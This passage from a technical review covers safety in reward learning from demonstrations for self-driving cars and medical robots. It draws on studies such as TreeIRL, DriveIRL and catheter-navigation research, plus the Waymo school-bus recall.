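An engineer who has a formal requirement can include it from the start when fitting the reward. *Learning from Demonstrations under Stochastic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan, 2022) adds the requirement as a constraint on maximum causal entropy fitting. The method searches for the most random controller that matches the expert's feature counts and satisfies a formula such as "at every step, the chance of being near the hole is at most 10%".

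The program first solves the problem without the formula. If the result violates the formula, the program draws a straight boundary between that result and a point well inside the acceptable region, discards everything on the side containing the result, and solves again. On a 5 × 5 grid with a hole to avoid and a place to visit, the ordinary method scored −0.23 for robustness on the combined requirement, and the constrained method scored +1.07. The extra computing time grew roughly in proportion to the grid's width, for widths up to 64 cells.

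Matching the expert may violate the formula. The crosswalk driver keeps speed at 10% of crossings, but the requirement allows only 1%. The closest acceptable controller keeps speed at exactly 1%, which leaves no margin if the pedestrian rate is slightly higher than the engineer thinks, so fitting against a stricter limit is sensible.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, do without a reward and correct the copied movement directly. They train a neural network to minimise

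(distance from the demonstration) + η × (violation of the formula)

where the violation is zero when the movement satisfies the formula, and η sets how much imitation to give up. On an obstacle-avoidance task, the violation fell from 0.0695 to 0.0003 while the distance from the demonstration rose from 0.0046 to 0.0127.

They also taught a real robot to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The human operator had tended to tip the cup too early, so they added the rule "don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". They expected the robot to hold the cup level for longer. Instead, it mostly brought the cup to the container sooner, which also satisfies the rule. This was harmless with ducks, but a surgical robot that satisfied a rule in an unexpected way might break another, unwritten rule. Engineers should therefore check how a corrected controller passes, as well as whether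 it passes.

### Asking people why

People can also supply the missing information about hazards. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a person play a racing game inside a learned simulator, sometimes driving off the road on purpose. The person then reviewed pairs of short clips, judging whether each clip was safe and choosing between them only if both were.

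If only one clip is safe, the program gives it a label of 1. If both are safe, the preferred one gets 0.75. In the usual model of preferences, a label µ corresponds to a difference in return of ln(µ/(1 − µ)). This difference is about 1.1 for a label of 0.75 and grows without limit as the label approaches 1, so training pushes the returns of safe and unsafe clips as far apart as it can.

The 500 comparisons took about 66 minutes, only four minutes more than without the safety questions. The resulting car drove onto the grass significantly less often, but it also covered less track. Even falsifying 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little harm. But when more than about 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong, the controller's performance collapsed. Two people who judged the same clips disagreed on about 2% of those answers, so keeping the error rate below 15% seems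 achievable for clear-cut hazards.

The method provides information about which clips are worse, but not about how much risk is acceptable. At the crosswalk, it would give collisions a large penalty without ensuring that this is 4 million times the penalty for a second's delay, so the engineer still has to check that ratio.

### Guards in operation

A guard checks each action as the machine runs and changes any it can't show to be safe. It doesn't change the reward or the trained controller, so it can protect against faults in either. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares the main kinds of guard.

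| Guard | What it does | What it needs to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Makes the smallest change that keeps the machine in a safe region | Equations of motion, a bound on disturbances and the barrier function | Finding the function, especially with moving obstacles |
| Shield built from a logic formula | Blocks actions that could lead to a violation | A finite model of which states can follow which | Building it takes exponentially longer as states increase |
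| Predictive control | Requires a short plan that ends in a safe state | A model of the motion and a set of states where the machine can remain safe | Often limited to linear models at high speed |
| Fallback manoeuvre | Substitutes a prepared action, such as an emergency stop | Proof that the manoeuvre works wherever it may begin | Can interrupt the task more than necessary |

In all of them, the guard allows an action only if a safe action will still be available afterwards. For the car, this could mean always being able to stop before the point where someone might step out. With a 0.3-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the guard would allow 37 km/h at 12 metres from that point and 16 km/h at 3 metres. At zero metres it would allow no speed, so the car could never pass the van. The engineer therefore has to assume something about pedestrians too, such as their top speed. Krasowski and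 colleagues note that designers often weaken the requirement to "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable collisions that others cause.

One study tested guards on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. The guarded controllers never broke the safety rule, even during training, while the unguarded ones still broke it after training had converged. Replacing an unsafe action with a safe one worked better on average than moving it to the nearest safe one or limiting the controller to safe actions before it chose.

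A guard works only when its sensors detect the hazard. If it relies on the same software that misses the van at 1 crossing in 50, it won't slow the car at those crossings either, and the collision rate stays at twice the limit. If the guard has its own sensor that independently misses 1 van in 50, both fail together at only 1 crossing in 2,500, and the collision rate is well within the limit.

### A large penalty or a hard limit

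Researchers disagree about whether safety belongs inside the reward, as a large penalty, or outside it, as a limit.

A penalty doesn't require a model of the machine, because the controller can learn from experience which actions lead to trouble. It also works when every option is bad. If a child runs out too close for the car to avoid a collision, a hard limit on collisions rules out every action without ranking them, but a penalty that grows with impact speed still favours braking. A penalty is sufficient at the crosswalk, because a collision weight of at least 4 million times the delay weight meets the limit on every street.

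That last result depends on the 4 seconds lost by slowing. Suppose that on another road the safe option is a detour that adds 40 seconds. With the same weights, the car takes the risky route whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 in 100,000, so it accepts up to ten times the fixed limit of one in a million. The right penalty therefore changes with how much the car gains by taking the risk. Krasowski and colleagues regard penalties as suitable where unsafe actions do no major damage. They add that even a correct reward doesn't guarantee a safe controller, particularly in unfamiliar states, and the cart-pole failures that König and colleagues found support this.

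For cars and medical robots, the case for the limit is stronger wherever a written requirement sets one and the engineer has a model good enough to enforce it. The penalty is still worth keeping. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, the best results came from using a guard and also penalising the controller each time the guard stepped in. The controller then learned to avoid situations that triggered the guard instead of relying on it. Those were two small simulated tasks, but the reasoning should hold more widely. The penalty also ranks the outcomes that remain when the limit can't be met.

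### Testing the repair on fresh cases

A repaired reward can pass the tests it failed and still have the fault. Reward A fails on the street where a pedestrian steps out once in 100,000 crossings. An engineer who raises b until that test passes will stop with b just above 400,000 times a. The requirement covers every street, but on a street where someone steps out once in 200,000 crossings, the car then keeps its speed and has five times as many collisions as the limit allows.

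Innes and Ramamoorthy measured a similar effect. They trained one network to satisfy each formula on the training data only, and another on counterexamples that a program found near the training data. On 20 unseen inputs, the average violation of a rule to stay within bounds was 0.0022 for the first and 0.0002 for the second. The improvement was small on their other three rules. They suspect that the training data contained few violations of the bounds, as is usual with rare hazards.

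Repairs can also create new failures. In a harder version of the racing game, Kazantzidis and colleagues gave less weight to avoiding other cars, and the car hit more potholes because collisions pushed it into them. Every repair therefore calls for rerunning the tests the controller used to pass.

An exhaustive check of a model, as in Zhou and Li's loop, covers every case in that model, though the repair can still depend on errors in the model. With sampled tests, the engineer needs to hold back some hazard cases and not look at them while making repairs. Holding back whole groups, such as all the cyclists or all the scenes from one district, is better than holding back a random selection, which will contain near copies of the cases used for the repair. Ideally, someone other than the engineer making the repairs writes the held-back cases.

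Held-back cases also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose an unsafe controller has a 5% chance of passing the held-back test by luck. If the engineer tries 20 unsafe versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Once a failure on a held-back case has influenced a repair, that case belongs with the ordinary tests, and the engineer needs a new held-back case.

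## Self-driving vehicles: what has been recovered and what has been checked

Engineers who use recovered rewards in driving systems have mostly used them to make the car drive smoothly and naturally, and have written the safety rules by hand. The best-documented examples come from Motional, which has tested two such systems on public roads in Las Vegas. Waymo's published research instead combines imitation with a small hand-written safety reward.

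### Early systems

This line of work begins with the five driving styles that Abbeel and Ng recovered in a simulator. Later systems replaced the few readable weights that described each style with neural networks that assign a cost to every point on a map around the car. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) points out that much of the training for these cost maps goes into places the car couldn't reach.

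*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a Motional planner that used a recovered reward to drive a car in dense city traffic. The planner learned from about 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas, excluding clips with lane changes. It generates 50 to 150 plans, from hard braking to moderate acceleration, and a neural network with about 88,700 parameters picks one. The network's features include the time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the speed limit, and jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. The recovery method is the maximum-entropy model applied to a finite list of candidate plans.

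An optional hand-written filter removes unsafe plans before the network scores them. It assumes that every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s², and that the car follows the plan for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the car would come within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead, the filter discards the plan.

In simulation, leaving out the time-to-collision feature raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%. The choice of demonstrations mattered almost as much. The list of plans never includes the human's exact path, so the training program uses the closest plan as the demonstration instead. When Phan-Minh and colleagues didn't first remove the plans that might be unsafe, the collision rate was 3.6%.

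On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the safety driver stepped in twice because of its behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only in areas where the test plan required it. Both distances are too short to reveal much about rare hazards.

### Two rewards in one planner

Motional's next planner uses a hand-written reward and a recovered one. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed list of plans with a tree search, which tries out sequences of braking and accelerating and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. The hand-written reward guides the search, which returns 100 candidate plans covering the next eight seconds. The recovered reward, a maximum-entropy scorer trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving, then picks the most human-like plan. The planner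 controls only the car's speed along the middle of a lane.

Tomov and colleagues publish the weights of the hand-written reward, so anyone can work out its trade-offs. At a speed limit of 15 m/s, the reward deducts 24 points for standing still for all eight seconds. It deducts 1,000 points for each half-second step of driving into a stationary car at 10 m/s. The penalty for a predicted collision will therefore outweigh the penalty for any delay the planner could avoid by colliding.

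The search treats the most likely prediction as certain. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van has no predicted path, so the search would not penalise a plan that passes the van without slowing, however high the collision weight. The learned scorer could still rank a slower plan higher, but only if the recorded drivers slowed in such places and the search had kept a slower plan on the list.

The table compares TreeIRL with both versions of DriveIRL and with TreeIRL's own search run without the scorer. The simulated cut-ins are 134 difficult cases in nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded traffic. The other simulations use a more realistic simulator that runs the car's full software.

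| Measure | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per difficult cut-in | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Red-light violations per 30-second simulation | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Seconds over the speed limit per 30-second simulation | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Miles driven autonomously on public roads | 116 | 64 | 88 | 268 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
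| Miles per takeover at a traffic light | 19 | 8 | 13 | 67 |

TreeIRL did best on the road, with 15 safety takeovers in 268 miles. Four of these prevented traffic-light violations, and none involved a cut-in or the vehicle ahead. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of cut-in takeovers could still be as high as one in 90 miles. Tomov and colleagues replayed takeovers in simulation and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision without the intervention.

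Adding the learned scorer to the search more than doubled the distance between takeovers and increased the distance between uncomfortable moments from 1.4 to 2.4 miles. Tomov and colleagues say the search handles safety and the scorer handles comfort, though the scorer seems to have helped with both.

### Fitted to people, tested in simulation

In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (October 2026) fitted a reward to people driving real vehicles but tested the result only in simulation. They wanted two small one-person electric vehicles to travel side by side so that the passengers could talk. Ten pairs of people drove them around an office corridor for 409 minutes in total, half of it among traffic cones. The reward's features include the distance and angle between the vehicles, speed, acceleration and position in the lane.

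The drivers were nearly always cruising, and Morales and Ferreri realised that a fit without slow driving would not penalise standing still. They therefore took a quarter of their 900 training samples from moments below 0.6 m/s. The maximum-entropy fit predicted the choices of drivers left out of it well, ranking them above about 90% of the alternatives on average. Several weights in the final planner still differ from the fitted ones. The fit evaluates single moments, so it can't reveal faults that build up over a run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place.

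Safety comes from hard rules that no weight can override. A vehicle moves only if its whole body will stay clear for the next half second and it can then brake to a stop without contact. In 48 simulated runs, half with cone layouts that no one had driven, neither vehicle touched a wall or a cone. This is consistent with a true contact rate of up to 6% of runs.

The faults that Morales and Ferreri found during development are as informative as the final result. An early clearance check measured from the vehicle's centre and reported free space when a corner of the body was inside a wall. The program that evaluated the runs used the same check and missed the contact too. In another version, cone positions reached the planner seconds late, and the vehicles drove into cones that were not yet on its map. These collisions showed up only when contact was measured against the true cone positions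 instead of the planner's map.

### Imitation plus a safety reward

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at Waymo, reported in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were too few for plain imitation of drivers to handle complex driving. They altered the recorded driving to create collisions and departures from the road, and penalized these events in training. These synthetic failures fill empty rows of the coverage table. The resulting controller drove a real car.

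Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, measured the weakness on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They divided the recordings into ten-second segments and trained a classifier to predict which ones would lead to a collision or near miss when a Waymo planner drove them again in simulation. They then trained controllers to maximise

average return + λ × (log-likelihood of the recorded actions)

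where λ sets the weight on imitation. The hand-written reward penalises only coming within a metre of another road user or of the road's edge. The table gives the percentage of segments in which the controller hit something or left the road. All four controllers trained on the hardest 10% of the data.

| Method | Hardest 1% of segments | All segments | Share of the human's route covered |
|---|---|---|---|
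| Behavior cloning | 5.8 | 3.6 | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.2 | 2.5 | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3 | 5.6 | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6 | 2.8 | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined controller failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation. Behavior cloning trained on all the data did much worse, failing in 9.7% of these segments. In one of them, the adversarial controller hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined controller left enough room. Over all segments, though, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often than the combined controller and covered more of the route.

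The reward would fail some of the ordering tests. The penalty for touching another road user is at most 1 point per step at any speed, while the penalty for being a metre off the road is 2. A car that leaves the road to avoid someone therefore scores worse than one that hits them, if the contact lasts as long as the time off the road. The discount factor is 0.92, so at the recordings' 15 steps a second, a collision three seconds ahead counts for about 2% as much as an immediate one. The reward also has no term for traffic rules, and Lu and colleagues attribute a few failures to this.

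More recent work adds information about danger in other ways. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* uses expert behaviour, collision risk and departures from the road to determine which reachable positions should score higher. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes a method that refines safety constraints each time a user takes over.

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward without demonstrations. During training, one model scores how well an overhead view of the scene matches written descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. When a detector finds a safety-critical object, a larger vision-language model also describes the risk. In the CARLA simulator, collision severity fell to 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the best earlier method of this type. Collisions stayed rare even without an explicit penalty for them. A reward built this way could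 cover hazards that no expert has demonstrated, but it is only as reliable as the models' assessments of danger.

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) leaves the existing controller unchanged and adds a correction that acts only in states where the original controller would eventually fail but the car can still get back to a state that the controller handles safely. In 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, the correction reduced safety incidents by 48%. The safety guarantee requires identifying these states exactly, but in practice neural networks estimate them, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

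All these papers describe research controllers, and commercial robotaxis may work differently. Official documents only partly describe the software in Waymo's taxis. They mention predictions of what other road users will do, priorities between competing behaviours and remote human assistance, but do not specify which parts Waymo trained and which it wrote by hand.

### The stopped school buses

Those documents exist because Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. The written rule is simple. In Texas, for example, a driver must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped. The second half of the rule could be:

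G (stopped for bus → (stopped U signals off))

The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident involving a self-driving car and a bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own explanation. The software included features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software, which ran on 3,067 vehicles, in December. With the update, moving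 out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Topka's email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district alone.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes a further violation in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so a reward fitted to ordinary traffic on that street might well favour passing.

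In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

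Waymo's account of the incidents before the update points to prediction and planning. The cars were already yielding to the bus, so they had presumably recognised it. The software ranked two rules in the wrong order, the problem that rulebooks address. The recall report doesn't mention a reward function, and its field for the cause is blank, so there is no evidence that a faulty reward was responsible. In the January case, the immediate trigger was a human error, and investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA is still investigating the causes of the other later incidents.

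Whatever the causes turn out to be, the old tests need to be rerun after a software update, just as they do after a repair. The tests also need evidence from outside the car. In the January run, the cameras on the bus showed that the assistant's "No" was wrong. If the car's log had recorded that answer as fact, the run would have satisfied the formula above.

### One system, step by step

TreeIRL is the best published case to compare with the full procedure, because Tomov and colleagues describe it in detail and used it to drive on real roads.

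| Step | What Tomov and colleagues did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirements formally | Defined measures for collisions, red lights, speeding and following distance, without tolerated rates or links to a law or standard | Partly done |
| Find omitted hazards | Collected difficult road events for simulation, but published no count of what the 1,360 hours lack | Partly done |
| Recover a reward | Trained a maximum-entropy scorer on expert driving | Done |
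| Look for other rewards that fit equally well | Nothing reported | Left out |
| Infer limits separately | Wrote collision and clearance penalties by hand | Left out |
| Test the reward directly | Judged the scorer only by how the car drove | Left out |
| Check the controller | Ran thousands of simulations and 268 road miles, without a proof, a directed search for failures or a bound on the failure rate | Partly done |
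| Correct or guard | Used the search to supply mostly safe plans, with a safety driver in the car but no separate collision filter | Partly done |

The search favours safe plans, but the published design has no later step that removes colliding plans from the 100 candidates, so the learned scorer, which makes the final selection, could choose one. DriveIRL filters out such plans. Its filtered version was somewhat less comfortable than the unfiltered one but had slightly fewer collisions in the difficult cut-ins.

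Testing the rewards would have been the easiest step to add. The hand-written reward gives the same penalty for driving 1 m/s above the speed limit as for driving 1 m/s below it, so it fails a test that checks whether speeding is ranked worse, which takes a minute to write. The learned scorer could be tested the same way, for example by checking that it ranks a plan that runs a red light or hits a pedestrian below one that doesn't.

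## Medical robots: what has been recovered and what has been checked

Work on recovered rewards is less advanced in medicine than in driving. Researchers have fitted rewards for steering catheters, cutting tissue and positioning ultrasound probes, and have tested the results in simulators, on phantoms (physical models of body parts) and on animal tissue. Shahid and colleagues reviewed studies up to March 2026 and found no report of a controller trained by reinforcement learning working on its own inside a living person.

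### Twenty demonstrations from a keyboard

The best-documented case is mechanical thrombectomy, an emergency stroke treatment in which a doctor threads a wire and a catheter from the groin to the brain and pulls out the clot. Few hospitals offer it, and a robot might let more do so. In *Autonomous Navigation of Catheters and Guidewires in Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2024) simulated the first part of the route, from an artery in the pelvis to the internal carotid artery in the neck.

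An operator used a keyboard to steer the devices to ten targets in the right carotid and ten in the left. All 20 runs used the same blood vessels, which the researchers had combined from two CT scans. A neural network took as its features the operator's actions, the target's position and the coordinates of three points at the tip of each device. The researchers fitted one reward for each side with a maximum-entropy method.

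In the published formula for the fit, the probability of an action is proportional to e^r, where r is the reward for that step alone. The usual model instead uses the return from that step onwards. If the program follows the published formula, the fitted reward equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability plus a number that depends only on the state. This is close to the reward that Rawat and Rust warn about, which amounts to copying the expert.

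Robertshaw and colleagues then trained controllers on three rewards: a hand-written one, the recovered one, and a combination of the two. The hand-written one gives 1 point for reaching the target, deducts 0.005 per step, and rewards progress along the vessels. The combined one adds the recovered reward, multiplied by 0.001, to the hand-written one.

| Reward | Reached the target | Average time |
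|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 48% | 59.2 s |
| Hand-written | 96% | 24.9 s |
| Combined | 100% | 22.6 s |

These figures come from 100 simulated runs per controller, to targets not used in training. The demonstrations seem to have helped a little, but the difference between 96% and 100% is only just statistically significant. The researchers also tested each controller up to 40 times during training and reported its best result, which favours lucky results.

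The controller trained on the recovered reward did badly because it steered the wire into the wrong artery, in one example the left vertebral instead of the right carotid. The upper vertebral artery runs about 10 mm from the carotid on the same side, so a tip in the wrong vessel can be close to the target in a straight line but far from it along the vessels. Robertshaw and colleagues suspect that the reward was high there because it ignored the vessel walls. An engineer could have found this fault before any training by scoring two clips that end 10 mm from the target, one in the correct artery and one in the wrong one. The hand-written part of the combined reward corrects the fault by measuring distance along the vessels.

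### What the study can say about injury

The study provides almost no evidence about vessel injury. The simulated walls were rigid, so they could not stretch or tear. The researchers reported success, time and how far the failed runs got, but not contact force. The success rate could therefore be 100% even if the wire scraped along the artery all the way up.

Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics*, give injury rates for real procedures of 1% for perforating a vessel, 2% for tearing its lining and 9% for sending pieces of clot further into the brain. Even if the 20 demonstrations had been real operations, there would have been an 82% chance that none included a perforation. Because they were recorded in a simulator with rigid walls, the coverage table has to list all three injuries as "not recorded".

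### A force penalty, and its price

The group added force to the reward in its next study. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels*, Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2025) simulated the second part of the journey, from the carotid into the brain, using finer devices. A robotics engineer recorded 40 keyboard demonstrations in the vessels of ten patients, and the researchers held out the vessels of two more patients for testing.

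In one person's demonstrations, the force at the tip of the wire never exceeded 0.80 N, so the researchers penalised anything above 0.85 N. An operator using a keyboard feels no resistance and has no reason to press harder than the route requires, so this limit is weak evidence of how much force an artery can withstand.

With the recovered reward alone, the controller reached the target in only 44% of runs in a preliminary test, and the researchers dropped that option. The table shows the results for the other rewards on the two new patients.

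| Reward | Reached the target | Average time | Mean tip force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 93% | 8.1 s | 0.29 N |
| Hand-written, with force penalty | 78% | 4.5 s | 0.24 N |
| Combined | 88% | 13.6 s | 0.27 N |
| Combined, with force penalty | 96% | 7.0 s | 0.24 N |

The last row looks best, but the difference in success rate between it and the first row could easily be due to chance. Without the force penalty, adding the recovered reward lowered the success rate, so the small benefit in the 2024 study did not clearly carry over to new patients.

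The force penalty lowered the average force, but it is far too small to reflect the harm of an injury. Earlier work had proposed 1.5 N as the force at which a vessel ruptures. At that force the reward deducts 0.01 × (1.5 − 0.85) = 0.0065 points per step. Each step lasts about 0.13 seconds and loses 0.005 points for time, so under the hand-written terms the force penalty at the rupture threshold equals the penalty for about 0.17 seconds of delay. Pressing that hard for 100 steps loses 0.65 points, less than the 1 point gained for reaching the target. A run that risks rupture for 13 seconds and reaches the target therefore scores higher than an equally long, gentle run that stops just short. No simulated run exceeded 1.0 N, so the controllers did not exploit this weakness, but the reward would not discourage them from doing so in a patient whose vessels made pressing harder worthwhile.

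Robertshaw and colleagues point out that the robot needs force readings only during training, which reduces the equipment needed for clinical use. But without force readings in the clinic, no guard could stop the robot when the force gets too high.

### From the simulator to a phantom

The group then looked for better ways to train the controller. In *World Model for AI Autonomous Navigation in Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Granados and Booth (2025) used a program that learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans with those predictions. It succeeded in 65% of runs across ten patients' vessels, compared with 37% for the earlier method.

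The first physical tests used a hand-written reward with no force term. In *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in simulation and then tested them on a robot with a 3D-printed copy of one patient's vessels. The controller trained on ten patients reached the right common carotid artery in all 10 runs. It never reached the left one in 10 runs, although it had succeeded in every simulated run in the same anatomy. The researchers suspect that differences in friction and device behavior caused the failures. The left side is hard to reach with the straight catheter they used, and an experienced specialist succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts.

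*Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models* (Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) then tested the planning program on five new patients in simulation, where it succeeded in 58% of runs. Under X-ray guidance, the program succeeded in 17 of 25 runs in a phantom modelled on a patient from the training set. In one of the eight failures, the device left the phantom at the start of the aorta, which in a patient leads into the heart.

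Force was measured only in simulation, and the paper compares its mean, 0.15 N, with the 1.5 N rupture threshold. But a rule such as G (f ≤ 1.5) depends on the highest force in a run, and a wire that does damage for a tenth of a second can still have a low mean force. The highest force per run averaged 0.55 N, which is more relevant and still reassuring. The paper doesn't give the highest force in any single run, so readers can't check whether every run kept the rule.

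It is also unclear whether 1.5 N is the right limit. For the 2026 position statement, 22 specialists answered three rounds of questions. They agreed that simulators and phantoms should have deformable vessels and that researchers should measure force at the tip, at the base and on the vessel wall. They had no agreed figure for excessive force, because no one has a meaningful way to measure these forces in patients and relate them to harm. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest comparing a robot's forces with an expert's instead, but note that no suitable method exists yet.

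### Rewards learned from rankings

A reward can also be learned by comparing runs, even if none of them is good. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) applied this to cutting tissue with a heated tool. A program generated 1,800 poor runs in a simulator. In these runs, the tool wandered and sometimes reached the point where two pieces of tissue join. A network then learned a reward that gives the better run of each pair a higher return. The reward was computed from the tool's position and compressed depth-camera images.

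In simulation, the resulting controller reached the join in about 80% of runs, compared with almost 90% for one trained on the true reward. The robot then succeeded in 5 of 7 trials cutting real beef muscle, which is consistent with a true success rate from 29% to 96%. In both failures it stopped just short of the join, and Karimi and colleagues found that the camera data in those trials looked unlike the simulated tissue.

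A hand-written formula, not a person, ranked the runs, using only the distance between the tool and the join. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a known reward, not that it can capture a surgeon's judgement. The formula ignores how deep the tool cuts and what else it burns. On unseen pairs of runs, the recovered reward agreed with the formula about 77% of the time. This tests the reward directly, but an average can hide dangerous errors.

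Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Robotic Sonographer*, learned an ultrasound reward from a few expert scans. Their program automatically ranks pairs of images from the scans, and a network learns to score images by how close they are to the view the expert wanted. They tested the reward on images of human carotid arteries, phantoms and animal organs, but the robot scanned only phantoms, two of which contained animal organs. The reward scores images and has no term for contact force. If pressing harder brings the image closer to the expert's, the score goes up, so the force limit has to be set outside the reward.

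Ovinnikov, Beuret and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamentals of Arthroscopic Surgery Training and beyond*, recovered a reward with AIRL and used it to grade trainees on a simulator for keyhole joint surgery, which meant testing the reward itself. It ranked one virtual and five human participants in the same order as a hand-written score did. Speed alone would have put at least four of the six in the same order, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. As with reward C at the crosswalk, comparing pairs of runs that differ in only one respect would show what the reward measures.

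### When copying beat inverse reinforcement learning

*When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning* (Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on 50 videos of gallbladder removal. The task is to predict what the surgeon will do next, as a combination of instrument, action and target, such as a hook dissecting the gallbladder. The score is average precision, in per cent.

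| Method | Present action | 1 s ahead | 10 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 34.6 | 33.6 | 29.2 |
| Imitation plus inverse reinforcement learning | 33.1 | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning on video | 33.2 | 22.6 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcement learning in a learned world model | 33.1 | 14.0 | 3.1 |

The test counts a prediction as right only if the recorded surgeon did the same. If two steps can safely happen in either order, a controller that picks the order the surgeon didn't use gets no credit, even though the patient would do just as well. Imitation learning trains a controller to match the surgeon, so the scoring favours it. Boels and colleagues make this argument themselves, and suggest that measures based on patient outcomes might favour reinforcement learning.

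I would not expect this to explain the whole difference for inverse reinforcement learning, however, and the first column gives a reason.

Identifying what the surgeon is doing now has only one right answer, yet adding inverse reinforcement learning lowered the score on that task by 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 points for predictions ten seconds ahead. The way the researchers built the reward probably matters too. They made its negative examples by sampling actions that differed from the expert's, so the reward penalizes any departure from the expert and adds little to imitation.

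### How medicine differs from driving

Anatomy varies more between patients than driving lanes vary between roads. In the first phantom study, the controller trained on ten patients reached the left common carotid artery in every run on one simulated patient, but in only 62% of runs across all ten. *Vascular geometry characterization for AI-based endovascular navigation* notes that many open benchmarks use simplified vessel shapes, so they may hide this problem.

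The data sets are also small. Robertshaw and colleagues had 20 demonstrations in 2024 and 40 in 2025, whereas TreeIRL's scorer learned from 1,360 hours of driving. More recordings would be of limited help, because most would still leave out contact force.

Simulators model rigid roads better than soft tissue, which stretches, slips and tears. Of the 220 studies Shahid and colleagues reviewed, only seven reported paired results in simulation and on physical equipment. In those seven, the physical success rate ranged from 10 percentage points above the simulated rate to 50 points below it. Most of the evidence in the review comes from simulation alone, and explicit safety limits, formal verification and regulatory evaluation are rare, appearing in fewer than 3% of the applied studies. The catheter controllers also require the tip's position, and *Toward real-time autonomous navigation* describes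 current tracking methods as unproven under clinically realistic conditions.

Medicine has an advantage in that a clinician can watch the whole procedure and stop the robot. Robertshaw and colleagues consider this kind of shared control the most realistic route into hospitals. But thrombectomy robots are mainly meant to serve hospitals without a specialist, so the person at the bedside may be unable to finish the procedure. The position statement leaves open what backup would be acceptable in those hospitals.

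### What the most autonomous systems learn from

The most autonomous hospital robots mostly carry out a plan within a narrow task. Of 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023, 86% only assist the surgeon, according to a study that Shahid and colleagues cite. Three reach "conditional autonomy", level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. They take prostate biopsies, prepare bone for joint replacements and harvest hair for transplants. A fourth robot, AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue by itself but follows the surgeon's plan.

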